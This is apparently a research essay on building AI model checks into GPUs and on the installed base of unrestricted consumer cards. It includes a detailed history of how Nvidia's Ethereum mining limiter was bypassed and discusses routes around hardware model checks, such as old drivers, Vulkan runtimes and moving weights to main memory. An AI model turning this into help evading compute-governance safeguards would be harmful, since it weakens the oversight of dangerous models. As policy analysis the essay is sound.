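Petrie and Aarne consider a system secure enough if getting around it would not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They would support the hardware with intelligence work, random inspections and incentives for whistleblowers. They compare this to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they think made secret violations less worthwhile even though it could not detect all of them. That precedent is discouraging, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program for years after it joined.

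The necessary level of security depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues use three categories:

- **Minimally adversarial:** attackers spend little and are very afraid of discovery.
- **Covertly adversarial:** attackers spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery.
- **Openly adversarial:** attackers spend very large amounts and don't care who finds out.

Signed firmware with rollback protection might be enough against the first group. Inspections and seals that reveal tampering could deter the second. The third calls for hardware that disables itself. Private GPU owners don't fit well into any of these groups, because they have small budgets but little reason to fear discovery.

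The argument from scale does not hold for encrypted weights, because an attacker needs only one compromised device to copy the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic refer to RAND's five security levels for model weights. The top two are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. At the highest level, RAND recommends that developers employ experts to look for undiscovered flaws in the components that protect the weights.

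Petrie and Aarne's standard seems achievable against companies doing large training runs. Few companies can afford such runs, and those that can have a lot to lose if caught. They also need fairly new chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. If generations are two years apart, a check on a new chip would have to hold for roughly five or six years. A government that openly broke an agreement would be harder to stop, since it could assign thousands of experts to defeating the checks.

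The check would have to hold for much longer to restrict private use of a finished model. A chip that can run a given model today will still be able to run it in ten years, so fixing a flaw in the next generation of chips doesn't restrict that model on older chips.

Stopping most people may also not be enough. Suppose 1,000 people want to run a forbidden model, and the difficulty of a physical attack stops 99% of them. Leaving ten people able to run it would be a great improvement if the model is mainly useful for spam, but ten might be far too many if it could help someone start a pandemic. And if one of the ten finds a way to defeat the checks with software and publishes it, the other 990 can run the model too.

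The standard could still work against casual misuse, as long as nobody publishes an easy way around the check. But its value also depends on what other hardware the owner could use. If an older GPU without the check costs $2,000, raising the cost of defeating the check from $3,000 to $100,000 makes no difference to someone who can buy that one instead.

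## Whether the checks could reach consumer graphics cards

The closest precedent for a model check on a consumer graphics card is the limiter Nvidia put on its GeForce cards to detect Ethereum mining and slow it down. Nvidia introduced it in response to a shortage in early 2021, when people were buying up GPUs to mine the cryptocurrency and gamers had trouble finding any.

### The mining limiter

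A GPU mined Ethereum by trying huge numbers of inputs until one gave a hash below a target, and the network paid whoever succeeded. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the card's hash rate, the number of attempts per second, by around 50%. Nvidia did this for commercial reasons. It wanted gamers to get the gaming cards, and it launched a separate line of processors for miners on the same day.

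Ethereum mining was easy to recognize because each attempt read from dozens of random places in a table of several gigabytes. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* also described detection as simple but considered the block fragile, since miners would need to crack only one driver. Nvidia had insisted that the limiter used a "secure handshake" involving the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter* recalled that claim a few weeks later.

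By then Nvidia had accidentally undermined the limiter. In March 2021 it gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiting code. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card's signature check did not block this driver because its signature was genuine. The driver also had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. Nvidia withdrew it but could not recall the copies already released. The driver was for Windows, which limited the damage because the largest miners preferred Linux.

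Nvidia later extended the limiter to almost all newly made RTX 3000 cards. It left out the RTX 3090, which was too expensive to attract many miners. Software soon restored some of the limited cards to 70–80% of their full speed, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the mining company NiceHash said its program could fully unlock some of the limited cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022).

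Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022. About a month later, users noticed that Nvidia's latest drivers no longer applied the limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* relied on a Reddit user's report, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the change. An RTX 3080 Ti made 75 million attempts a second with an older driver and 103 million with the new one when mining Ethereum Classic, a currency with a nearly identical algorithm. The older driver was holding the card to about 73% of its full speed, not 50%, perhaps because mining programs had recovered some of the difference.

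### What carries over to AI models

The limiter shows that a manufacturer can put a check on a consumer card, connect it to signed code and sell the card in large numbers. It also supports Petrie's warning about flawed releases with valid signatures, because miners could keep the faulty driver for as long as they kept the card.

Recognizing a model would be much harder than recognizing Ethereum mining. Nvidia's engineers had to detect an algorithm that miners could not change, because the rest of the network would have rejected their results. Someone who runs a downloaded model can quantize it, fine-tune it or rearrange its weights without needing anyone else to accept the result. Nvidia also needed to recognize only one algorithm, while a denylist would need an entry for every forbidden model.

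A partial slowdown was more useful against miners, too. According to Smith, an unlimited RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit. At its list price of $329, it would have paid for itself in

329 ÷ 5 ≈ 66 days

At half the hash rate, a miner would have needed at least 132 days to recover the price of the card, long enough to put off anyone who worried that cryptocurrency prices would fall. Someone who wants a dangerous answer from a model doesn't need to recover that money. If a limiter cut their speed from 29 tokens a second to 14, they would simply wait twice as long.

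Finally, Nvidia now has a commercial reason not to restrict its consumer cards. The mining limiter helped it serve gamers while selling other products to miners, and Nvidia removed it once Ethereum no longer needed miners. But some customers buy expensive GeForce cards to run AI models at home, so Nvidia would probably need a legal requirement or a large payment to restrict that use.

### Which security features consumer cards have

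Consumer cards have the features that protect the manufacturer's own code, but mostly lack those that would let an outsider verify what a card is doing.

| Feature | GeForce | Radeon | Arc | Nvidia's data-center GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Processor that handles security or verifies firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attestation to a remote verifier | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not | Yes, since Hopper |
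| Trusted execution environment for AI work | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not | Yes, since Hopper |

Monfared and colleagues describe the firmware of current commercial GPUs as closed-source and signed by the vendor. Nvidia began requiring signatures on important firmware in its GeForce cards with the GTX 900 series in 2014. For years afterwards, even the expert volunteers who write Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia cards, could not run several generations of GeForce cards at full speed, because they had no signed firmware that would let them raise the clock speed.

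AMD's Radeon cards contain a security processor that validates the firmware for other parts of the GPU. Intel's Arc cards have a graphics security controller that does similar work. On a card with a model check, either could reject altered firmware. But the check would still need access to the weights, and a regulator could not get a trustworthy report from the card on whether the check was active.

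Consumer cards already hide some data from their owners. Certain films stream in 4K on a PC only if the GPU decrypts the video in a protected area that ordinary programs can't read. An AI developer might one day use a similar method to distribute encrypted model weights. Protecting video is much easier, though, because fixed circuits decode it, while a language model runs on the same programmable circuits as the owner's other software.

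Adding attestation to a future gaming card might not require many new circuits. Nvidia's RTX 5090 uses the same basic chip design as the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, for which Nvidia advertises confidential computing. Nvidia has not said publicly how much of the hardware for confidential computing is present but inactive on the gaming card.

Physical protection would be harder to add. An H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor, while a gaming card has separate memory chips on its circuit board, where people can reach them. Workshops in China have doubled the memory on RTX 4090 cards from 24 GB to 48 GB by replacing the memory chips. This shows that small businesses can do delicate work on gaming cards at a price customers will pay, although replacing the memory doesn't by itself defeat any security check.

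### New cards and updates

A model check would be easiest to introduce with a new generation of cards. A new card doesn't work with drivers from before its launch, so the manufacturer can make sure every compatible driver includes the check. Smith points out that until Nvidia's mistake, every driver that worked with the RTX 3060 included the limiter. The manufacturer could also set the card's minimum firmware version in the factory, so there would be no older firmware to go back to.

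Nvidia could deliver the check to existing cards with a driver update. Windows installs many driver updates automatically, so most owners would probably receive the check without noticing.

An owner who didn't want the update could keep the old driver, which would also load the old firmware. Rollback protection wouldn't prevent this, because it takes effect only after an owner installs the new version. Monfared and colleagues note that a vendor can no longer see how people use a GPU after it ships, so Nvidia would have trouble telling which cards still lacked the update.

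Gamers would eventually feel some pressure to update their drivers, since new games often need recent ones. Someone who uses a card only to run models doesn't have that reason to update. A reader commented below Smith's article that miners have no reason to install every new driver for features they won't use.

Manufacturers may also be reluctant to remove a function from something they have already sold. Nvidia applied the mining limiter only to newly made cards. Sony, however, removed the option to install Linux from existing PlayStation 3 consoles with an update in 2010. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online service and to games that required newer firmware. Sony later settled a US class action over the change. A GPU maker would have less to withhold from owners who refused an update, because a graphics card doesn't depend on an online service in the same way.

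### The argument for leaving consumer cards out

Aarne and Petrie consider whether an international agreement should exempt powerful consumer GPUs, require owners to register them, or ban their sale to consumers. They think an exemption would probably be enough, though they accept that the best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-center GPUs and may be better value for money.

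Their argument mostly concerns large projects. They doubt that anyone could ever train a leading model across many home computers, so an agreement could concentrate on data centers. If a government or major company tried to build a data center out of gaming cards instead, inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice, and the purchase would be more obvious the more of the world's supply it took. Governments could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary consumers. Large companies already avoid gaming cards for legal and practical reasons.

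Small-scale misuse is a separate problem, because a malicious person with a few gaming cards could fine-tune a model and run it. Aarne and Petrie argue that if flexHEG devices protected legitimate AI development, such people would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models, so their cards would be much less dangerous.

Aarne and Petrie also consider that small amounts of computing might turn out to be a serious threat anyway, and that governments might then want some version of flexHEG on the most powerful consumer cards. They think this would achieve little, because most of their mechanisms for preventing malicious use suit consumer cards poorly and nobody could realistically recall the cards already sold. The world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies, with help from AI, whether or not new cards had restrictions. The harm to trade and to ordinary users would therefore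 outweigh the benefits.

### Devices like games consoles

In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie suggest a cheaper measure, in which governments could encourage manufacturers to sell most consumer AI chips in devices like games consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software. Governments might do this with a small tax on general-purpose chips or on fast network connections between chips. If most people's needs were fairly narrow, most new chips would end up in devices that are hard to misuse.

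A console is a good illustration because its hardware is quite capable. The PlayStation 5 has 16 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 448 GB/s. A 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 10 GB, so bandwidth would limit its speed to

448 ÷ 10 ≈ 45 tokens per second

The console's owner can't normally run such a model, because the console accepts only programs on Sony's allowlist. Sony therefore doesn't have to recognize any model's weights.

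Manufacturers have had mixed success in stopping owners from running unapproved software on their devices. People have done it on several consoles, usually with older firmware. A commenter on *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* says Apple has done better, since nobody has published a way to unlock a recent iPhone with recent software, despite great interest. The commenter also reports an expert's view that Nvidia's security technology has had much less testing and probably still contains a flaw that specialists could exploit.

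The tax would mainly discourage stockpiling. If it added 5% to the price of a $2,000 card, someone buying 10,000 cards would pay an extra $1 million, while someone buying one would pay an extra $100. An extra $100 wouldn't stop a person with a specific dangerous purpose. But the tax might gradually reduce the number of general-purpose cards in circulation, so fewer people who came across a dangerous model would already own hardware that could run it.

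### Does the premise hold in 2026?

The premise about protected weights was doubtful when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025, since DeepSeek had already published the weights of its strongest models. It looks more doubtful now. The 2026 forum post describes open-weight models as not far behind the most powerful closed ones, and gives GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as an example. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, is another recent open-weight model. Anyone can download such models without stealing the weights or defeating a flexHEG.

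Aarne and Petrie could reply that these are not the most powerful models. They expect developers with more computing power to stay ahead and to use their better models to build defenses against weaker ones. If so, an agreement would only need to cover the most powerful models at any given time. How well this works depends on the length of the lead, and Hedlin cites an estimate of only four to seven months for cyber capabilities. A software company might fix the most serious flaws in its products in that time, but many of its customers would take longer to install the fixes.

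Consumer cards lack flexHEGs, but the size of the models provides some of the same protection. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory. The next table shows how many of these cards are needed to hold each model's weights alone at 4 bits per weight.

| Model size | Weights | RTX 5090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 2 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek V3) | 336 GB | 11 |

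Eleven cards would cost about $22,000 at the original list price and could draw more than 6 kilowatts, too much for an ordinary household socket. This would put off most hobbyists, though not a criminal group with a budget. It would be slower but much cheaper to keep the weights in the machine's main memory. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits. Sending these to a single card at 64 GB/s would allow

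64 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 3.5 tokens per second

So a single consumer card can run even a very large open-weight model, if its owner is patient.

The premise could become true for future models if governments or developers stopped the publication of weights above some level of capability. But flexHEG devices can't prevent publication on their own, because a developer can publish a model's weights whatever hardware it was trained on. The exemption for consumer cards therefore depends on a separate policy restricting open weights.

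That weakens Aarne and Petrie's claim that consumer cards are fairly harmless. It doesn't affect their other claim, that restricting new cards would achieve little while old ones remain available. The exemption may still be sensible, but mainly for this second reason, and governments that adopted it would be taking more risk than Aarne and Petrie's argument suggests.

### The 2023 and 2026 forum proposals

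*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* argues more directly for covering all new Nvidia cards. It proposes putting the certificate check in CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source software for running general programs on its GPUs. New GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA, so the post argues that by the time someone publishes an extremely dangerous model, the only cards that can run it efficiently will need a version that contains the check. People could still use clusters of older GPUs, but this would be slower and more expensive.

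The argument about versions is sound, and the RTX 3060 illustrates it. The argument about efficiency is weaker for consumer cards, because someone with one dangerous question can tolerate inefficiency that would make each token too expensive for a company serving millions of users.

Nvidia cards can also run models without CUDA. The popular runtime llama.cpp can use Vulkan, an interface that games use for graphics. Nvidia could add a check to its own Vulkan driver, but users could remove one from the open-source alternative. Only the signed firmware would be common to all of these routes, so the check would have to be there or in the silicon. The post's suggestion that the check could be as simple as a new feature in the next version of CUDA is therefore too optimistic for a card whose owner wants to avoid the check.

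*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* leaves open why Nvidia would agree. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a forum post from 2023, suggests that Nvidia might welcome even strict rules because smaller competitors would find them harder to meet. Nvidia's later campaign against kill switches makes this seem less likely.

The 2023 proposal builds on something Nvidia already does. The license for GeForce drivers forbids most uses in data centers, which pushes companies toward more expensive products. This is only a term in a contract, and the card doesn't enforce it. The proposal would add a technical lock:

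1. The hardware accepts only properly signed drivers.
2. A product made for machine learning disables itself unless it regularly receives a signed "green light" from a regulator.
3. The regulator keeps a record of who has owned each product, and carries out both random and targeted audits.
4. If the record has a gap or an owner refuses an audit, the regulator stops sending the green light.

The audits would mostly be physical visits, because the proposal's author considers it unrealistic to collect detailed data automatically. An isolated machine could receive its permission as a small file, much like the licenses Petrie later designed. A commenter objected that whoever controlled these permissions could shut down critical infrastructure. The author replied that other countries could have their own regulators, and that sensitive systems might need separate rules.

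The 2023 proposal would not apply to gaming cards. Its author is concerned with large projects and considers a company with 16 H100s far less of a risk than one with 140,000. The proposal explicitly does nothing about work spread across consumer hardware, on the grounds that large training runs are much harder to do efficiently over the internet. Its position on consumer cards is therefore the same as Aarne and Petrie's.

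One of its commenters takes the opposing view and suggests capping the memory of enthusiast cards at a level that regulators would adjust every year. The rule would be simple to enforce at the point of sale and wouldn't require the card to recognize anything. A 16 GB limit, for example, would keep the weights of any model above 32 billion parameters from fitting on one card at 4 bits per parameter.

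The author is wary of such a limit. Manufacturers could redesign their products to stay just below it, for instance by claiming that a device is two GPUs, with little effect on performance per dollar. Owners could also divide a model among several cards. The public would notice the limit far more than rules for data centers, because games and video editing also need a lot of memory. The author would consider it only if training across the internet became competitive. That would be a reason to worry about secret training, but it doesn't address people who run finished models.

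### Export rules for gaming cards

US export rules already treat the most powerful gaming cards as advanced AI chips. Under the rules that the Commerce Department issued in October 2023, a chip's score is

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The calculation uses the chip's highest result, without counting the extra speed that some chips get by skipping zeros. A chip that scores 4,800 or more falls into category 3A090 even if its maker doesn't design or market it for data centers. Data center chips can fall into the category with lower scores. Some well-known Nvidia products have roughly the following scores, using 8-bit operations.

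| GPU | Trillions of operations per second | Score |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 660 | 5,280 |
| RTX 4090 D | 588 | 4,700 |
| RTX 5090 | 838 | 6,700 |
| RTX 5090 D | 594 | 4,750 |
| H100 | 1,980 | 15,840 |

Nvidia designed the two "D" models for China, and their scores are just below the limit. The rules treated gaming cards more leniently than data-center chips by sometimes letting an exporter notify the Commerce Department in advance instead of applying for a full license. The government has changed the rules several times since.

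Aarne and Petrie see category 3A090 as evidence that governments can define AI chips well enough to regulate them. They think the 2023 version covered the relevant chips, and that buyers who had been getting around the rules legally turned to smuggling instead. But the score measures arithmetic speed, while someone running a model alone is limited mainly by memory bandwidth. The RTX 4090 and the 4090 D both have 24 GB of memory and about 1,000 GB/s of bandwidth, so either card would be limited to about 50 tokens a second with a model that takes up 20 GB. Restricting arithmetic speed mainly affects training and busy servers.

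These rules also govern only where a company may send a card. They don't require the card to check anything, and they don't restrict an owner in the United States.

The Chip Security Act's original Senate text, published on GovInfo, covered any integrated circuit in category 3A090, which presumably included chips like the RTX 4090's. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee kept that definition but allowed the Commerce Secretary to narrow it to products marketed for AI data centers. Huizenga's amendment required the Secretary to do so. It excludes gaming cards based on how the maker designs or markets the product, so it would still cover a server card with the same chip as a GeForce card. The final version will probably keep this exclusion, if Eastland's sources are right that negotiators changed little.

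## The unrestricted GPUs already in use

Tens of millions of unrestricted GPUs would already be in people's computers when any restriction on new ones took effect. Nobody seems to publish a count of them by memory size, but sales figures and a survey of gamers allow a rough estimate.

### Counting the cards

Manufacturers shipped 11.2 million desktop graphics cards in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market analyst Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*. Peddie puts shipments for 2025 at 44.8 million. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026), which uses data from the same firm, gives 24.3 million for the first half of 2026. The total since the start of 2025 is therefore

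44.8 + 24.3 + 11.2 ≈ 80 million

The firm's total includes cards for workstations, servers and scientific instruments as well as home PCs, according to I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25*, but it leaves out laptops. Tom's Hardware estimates that Nvidia shipped about 6.1 million GPUs for laptops and compact PCs in the second quarter of 2026, roughly half as many as all desktop cards.

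The number of older cards still in use is much less certain. Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) forecast that 119 million desktop cards would be in use by the end of 2028. A year later, *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) forecast 152 million by the end of 2029, and the next quarterly report, according to I-Connect007, raised this to 172 million. That report also lowered the sales forecast, from a decline of 0.7% a year to a decline of 5.9%. Forecasting more cards in use despite fewer sales suggests that the firm changed its assumptions about how long cards last or which ones to count. An estimate of 150 million cards in use today seems reasonable, but it could be wrong by tens of millions.

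The best source for memory sizes is the monthly survey by Valve, which runs the game store Steam. The next table applies the survey's results to 150 million cards, using the July figures from tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) and the November figures from IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). The last column shows the largest model that fits at 4 bits per weight if a quarter of the memory stays free for the conversation and the display.

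| Memory | July share | November share | Cards | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 25.3% | 35.0% | 38–53 million | 12 billion parameters |
| 12 GB | 12.9% | 20.8% | 19–31 million | 18 billion |
| 16 GB | 25.9% | 17.1% | 26–39 million | 24 billion |
| 24 GB | 5.4% | 2.3% | 3–8 million | 36 billion |

The two months differ too much for purchases to explain. In November alone, the share with 16 GB fell by more than 9 percentage points, or about a third. A change in how Valve measures memory seems more likely than IT之家's explanation, the spread of new mainstream cards. HotHardware had already suspected that the July figure included integrated graphics, which share the computer's main memory, and PC Gamer (2026) reported that Valve had fixed an error in the memory figures for some cards. The November shares are therefore probably more accurate for separate graphics cards.

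The survey is also voluntary and covers people who play games on Steam rather than everyone who owns a GPU. Combining the lowest installed-base forecast with the November shares gives 23 million desktop cards with 16 or 24 GB of memory, while combining the highest forecast with the July shares gives 54 million. Neither figure includes 32 GB cards such as the RTX 5090.

### Replacing chips at the frontier

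Petrie and Aarne's replacement estimate concerns data-center chips. Petrie and Aarne expect that chip designers would need 1 to 4 years to add flexHEG hardware to all leading designs. After the new generation launched, the old one would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Adding the two ranges gives

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

The count begins when the manufacturer starts active work. If work started in January 2027, unrestricted chips would lose their importance at the frontier between late 2030 and late 2034. The first range is a rough guess, because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that a major change takes three years.

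The second range comes from Epoch AI, and it has little to do with chips wearing out. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips was growing about 2.3 times a year. If a generation made up all of that computing power and its maker then stopped selling it, its share after three years would be

1 ÷ 2.3³ ≈ 8%

even if every chip still worked. Petrie and Aarne note that old chips would stay relevant for longer if this growth slowed.

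For someone who runs a downloaded model at home, an old card stays useful until it breaks, because that person isn't competing with growing data centers. Data center owners also have limited space and electricity, so they have a reason to replace working chips with more efficient ones. Those limits matter much less to someone who uses one card for an hour a day.

When frontier AI companies replace their unrestricted chips, they could increase the supply available for private use. They can sell the chips they no longer need, and hobbyists already buy retired data-center cards because the cards offer a lot of memory for the price.

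### How long the cards last

A simple model assumes that a fixed fraction of the cards stops working each year. If half of them are gone after h years, the share still working after t years is

share = (1/2)^(t/h)

The GTX 1650, a cheap card from 2019, gives some idea of h. In autumn 2025, 3.02% of Steam users had one, according to Maulana (2025), in *Steam Hardware Survey Reveals Interesting Insight Into PC Gamers’ VRAM Use*. By November 2026, the figure was 2.41%, according to The Geek's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam*. If the decline took one year, then

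h = ln 2 ÷ ln(3.02 ÷ 2.41) ≈ 3 years

Forecasts of the installed base also suggest a half-life of around three years. The 172 million cards expected to be in use by 2029 equal 3.8 years of sales at the 2025 rate, or 5.1 years at the rate Peddie expects for 2028. That suggests an average life of four or five years, and in this model the average life is 1.44 times the half-life.

But a card that leaves a gaming PC may still work. Its owner may have sold it, given it to a relative or put it in a drawer, so three years is better understood as the half-life of the first owner's use. Some old cards also remain common in gaming PCs. More than seven years after its release, the GTX 1650 was still more common on Steam than the much faster RTX 5080. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* also takes the popularity of the RTX 3060, from 2021, as a sign that players aren't rushing to buy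 new hardware.

Evidence on actual breakdowns is harder to find, but Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, gives a pessimistic limit. If every interruption had permanently destroyed one of the 16,000 GPUs, half of them would have failed after about 3.5 years of constant heavy use. But some interruptions had nothing to do with the GPUs, and restarting a GPU often fixes a fault. A gaming card is also idle much of the time, and its fans, which wear out, are cheap to replace. A half-life of ten years for working cards seems plausible, but it is a guess.

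The next table uses both half-lives. The last column applies them to the 29 million cards with 16 or 24 GB estimated from the November survey.

| Years from now | Half-life of 3 years | Half-life of 10 years | Cards still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 43% | 77% | 12–22 million |
| 7.9 | 16% | 58% | 5–17 million |
| 15 | 3% | 35% | 1–10 million |

So even if flexHEG chips took over frontier development on the slowest schedule, at least 5 million of today's larger gaming cards would probably still work by then. That many working cards might be acceptable for a limit on large training runs, but not for a rule against running a particular model on one card.

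The table covers only cards that already exist. Manufacturers would keep selling unrestricted ones while they designed the new hardware, so the total might not fall at all in the first few years. Replacement would also be slow once restricted cards went on sale. Peddie forecasts shipments of 33.6 million in 2028. Even if everyone who bought a card destroyed an old one, replacing 150 million would take

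150 ÷ 33.6 ≈ 4.5 years

High prices would slow the replacement of unrestricted GPUs. Peddie attributes the late-2026 fall in shipments partly to memory costs, which pushed card prices beyond what many buyers would pay. A restricted card would have to compete with unrestricted used cards, and it might cost more to make.

### Better models for the same card

The models that old cards can run are improving, even as the number of those cards falls. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Most of those open-weight models are too large for a gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single high-end gaming GPU performed as well as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

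Epoch AI attributes part of this progress to better GPUs, so the delay would be longer if the GPU stayed the same. It also warns that developers may tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks, so the delay in practical use may be longer than the scores suggest.

An RTX 3090 from 2020 shows the effect on a fixed card. Its 24 GB of memory can hold a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. The Chinese company Alibaba has released several generations of its Qwen models at this size. The scores below, from its technical reports, are for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

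| Model | Release | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B | April 2024 | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 65.5% |

The benchmark score available to the card's owner rose 21 percentage points in a year, without the owner buying anything. These scores are for the base models, before training to follow instructions, and quantization would probably reduce them slightly. One developer's results on one benchmark clearly show improvement, but they can't establish a general rate of progress.

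Newer models can also make an old card faster. The RTX 3090 has a memory bandwidth of 936 GB/s, which limits a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits to about 58 tokens a second. Qwen3 also includes a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters that uses only about 3 billion per token. Its theoretical limit on the same card is

936 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 620 tokens per second

Real speeds are far lower, but the difference is still large. The extra speed is especially useful for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer.

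Better small models also bring more cards within reach of a given ability. Alibaba says that its 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model performs about as well as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model it released seven months earlier. Suppose, more cautiously, that the size needed for some dangerous ability halves once a year, starting from 36 billion parameters. With the November survey and the shorter half-life of three years, the number of today's cards that could run such a model would change as follows:

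| Years from now | Parameters needed | Smallest suitable card | Suitable cards still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 billion | 24 GB | 3 million |
| 1 | 18 billion | 12 GB | 48 million |
| 2 | 9 billion | 8 GB | 71 million |

Over a third of the cards would be gone after two years, but the number able to run the model would be about 20 times higher. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because a small model can store only so much knowledge, and some abilities may be much harder to preserve in a small model than a score on multiple-choice questions. The calculation also assumes that someone keeps publishing better small models. If governments or developers stopped that, old cards could run nothing better than the weights already public. Limiting publication would therefore do more to restrict what old cards can run than any feature built into new cards.

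### What could make an old card useless

The strongest open-weight models may become too large for a card's memory. Models such as DeepSeek V3 already are for most cards, although owners who accept slower output can keep the weights in main memory. Old cards would be less dangerous if the most dangerous abilities only ever appeared in very large models. But smaller models may gain those abilities later, and an owner who needs a particular ability can use the smallest model that has it.

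Drivers are a weaker limit. In October 2025, Nvidia ended regular driver updates for its GTX 10 series, launched in 2016, but promised three more years of security fixes. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, also dropped support for those cards. The older drivers and CUDA versions still work, and runtimes such as llama.cpp can use either older CUDA versions or Vulkan. Eventually a new model might need a runtime that doesn't support the old software, and volunteers would then have to adapt the runtime.

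An old card may also lack circuits for newer number formats. The RTX 3090, unlike newer cards, can't multiply 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers directly. This usually slows a model down rather than preventing it from running, because a kernel can convert the compressed weights to 16-bit numbers just before multiplying. The slowdown is usually small for a single user, since the weights still move from memory as 4-bit numbers.

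### Registration, recall and retrofit

Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of existing data-center chips, using manufacturers' records and any existing government registries. They expect high coverage to be fairly easy to achieve, because a few multinational companies own most of the chips and keep them in a limited number of large data centers. Export rules already require these companies to keep records.

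Inspectors would then visit a random sample of the registered chips to check that the listed owners still controlled them and had not added them to a powerful unregistered cluster. Aarne and Petrie favor a low threshold for registration because a registry costs little, and governments could later extend oversight to weaker chips if those turned out to be dangerous.

Some of the registered chips could go back to a facility for retrofitting. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to add a guarantee processor to an existing machine. One is to plug it into a free expansion slot, since some of Nvidia's server trays have eight slots for storage drives and operators may not use all of them. Another is to replace the controller that manages the server. Either part would probably need a secure enclosure to stop the owner from disconnecting it.

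A data center suits this approach because one visit can cover thousands of chips. Inspectors can return to check that the new parts are still there, and an operator that removed them could lose its business. In a home, a technician would have to modify one card at a time, and the owner could remove the new part once the technician left. An ordinary gaming PC also has no server management controller to replace, and an enclosure around its graphics card would have to fit hundreds of card and case designs.

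Even finding the cards would be difficult. Shops may have records of the first buyer, but people resell cards privately and move them between computers. If a government did manage to register the 29 million larger cards, inspecting 1% of them each year would require 290,000 home visits, and each card would be inspected once a century on average. More frequent visits would cost more and be a major intrusion on people who mostly use their cards to play games.

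A voluntary recall avoids the intrusion, but the wrong people would keep their cards. If governments offered $500 each, buying back all 29 million would cost

29 million × $500 = $14.5 billion

If 90% of owners accepted the offer, 2.9 million unrestricted cards would remain. Their owners would include many of the people who most wanted to run forbidden models, as well as people who never heard about it.

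The data-center census would have gaps too. Aarne and Petrie accept that a government could hide a facility, perhaps by making companies falsify their records. They hope to reduce the uncounted computing power to a level comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. Even if they succeeded, the census would still not cover consumer chips.

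## Running models on CPUs, Apple chips and phones

A rule limited to graphics cards and data-center GPUs would leave out most processors that can run a language model. A computer can run one on its main processor (CPU) or on graphics circuits built into the same chip. Recent phones and laptops also have a neural processing unit (NPU), which speeds up the matrix arithmetic in AI models. If a government extended the rule to built-in graphics, it would have to regulate almost every new laptop and phone.

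The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier one for graphics cards, with 4-bit weights and a quarter of the memory left free.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop PC, using its CPU | 32–64 GB | 90 GB/s | 48–96 billion parameters |
| Server with two Xeon Gold 6454S CPUs | 1,000 GB | 614 GB/s | 1,500 billion |
| MacBook Pro with M5 | 24 GB | 153 GB/s | 36 billion |
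| Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | Up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 768 billion |
| PC with Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | Up to 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 192 billion |
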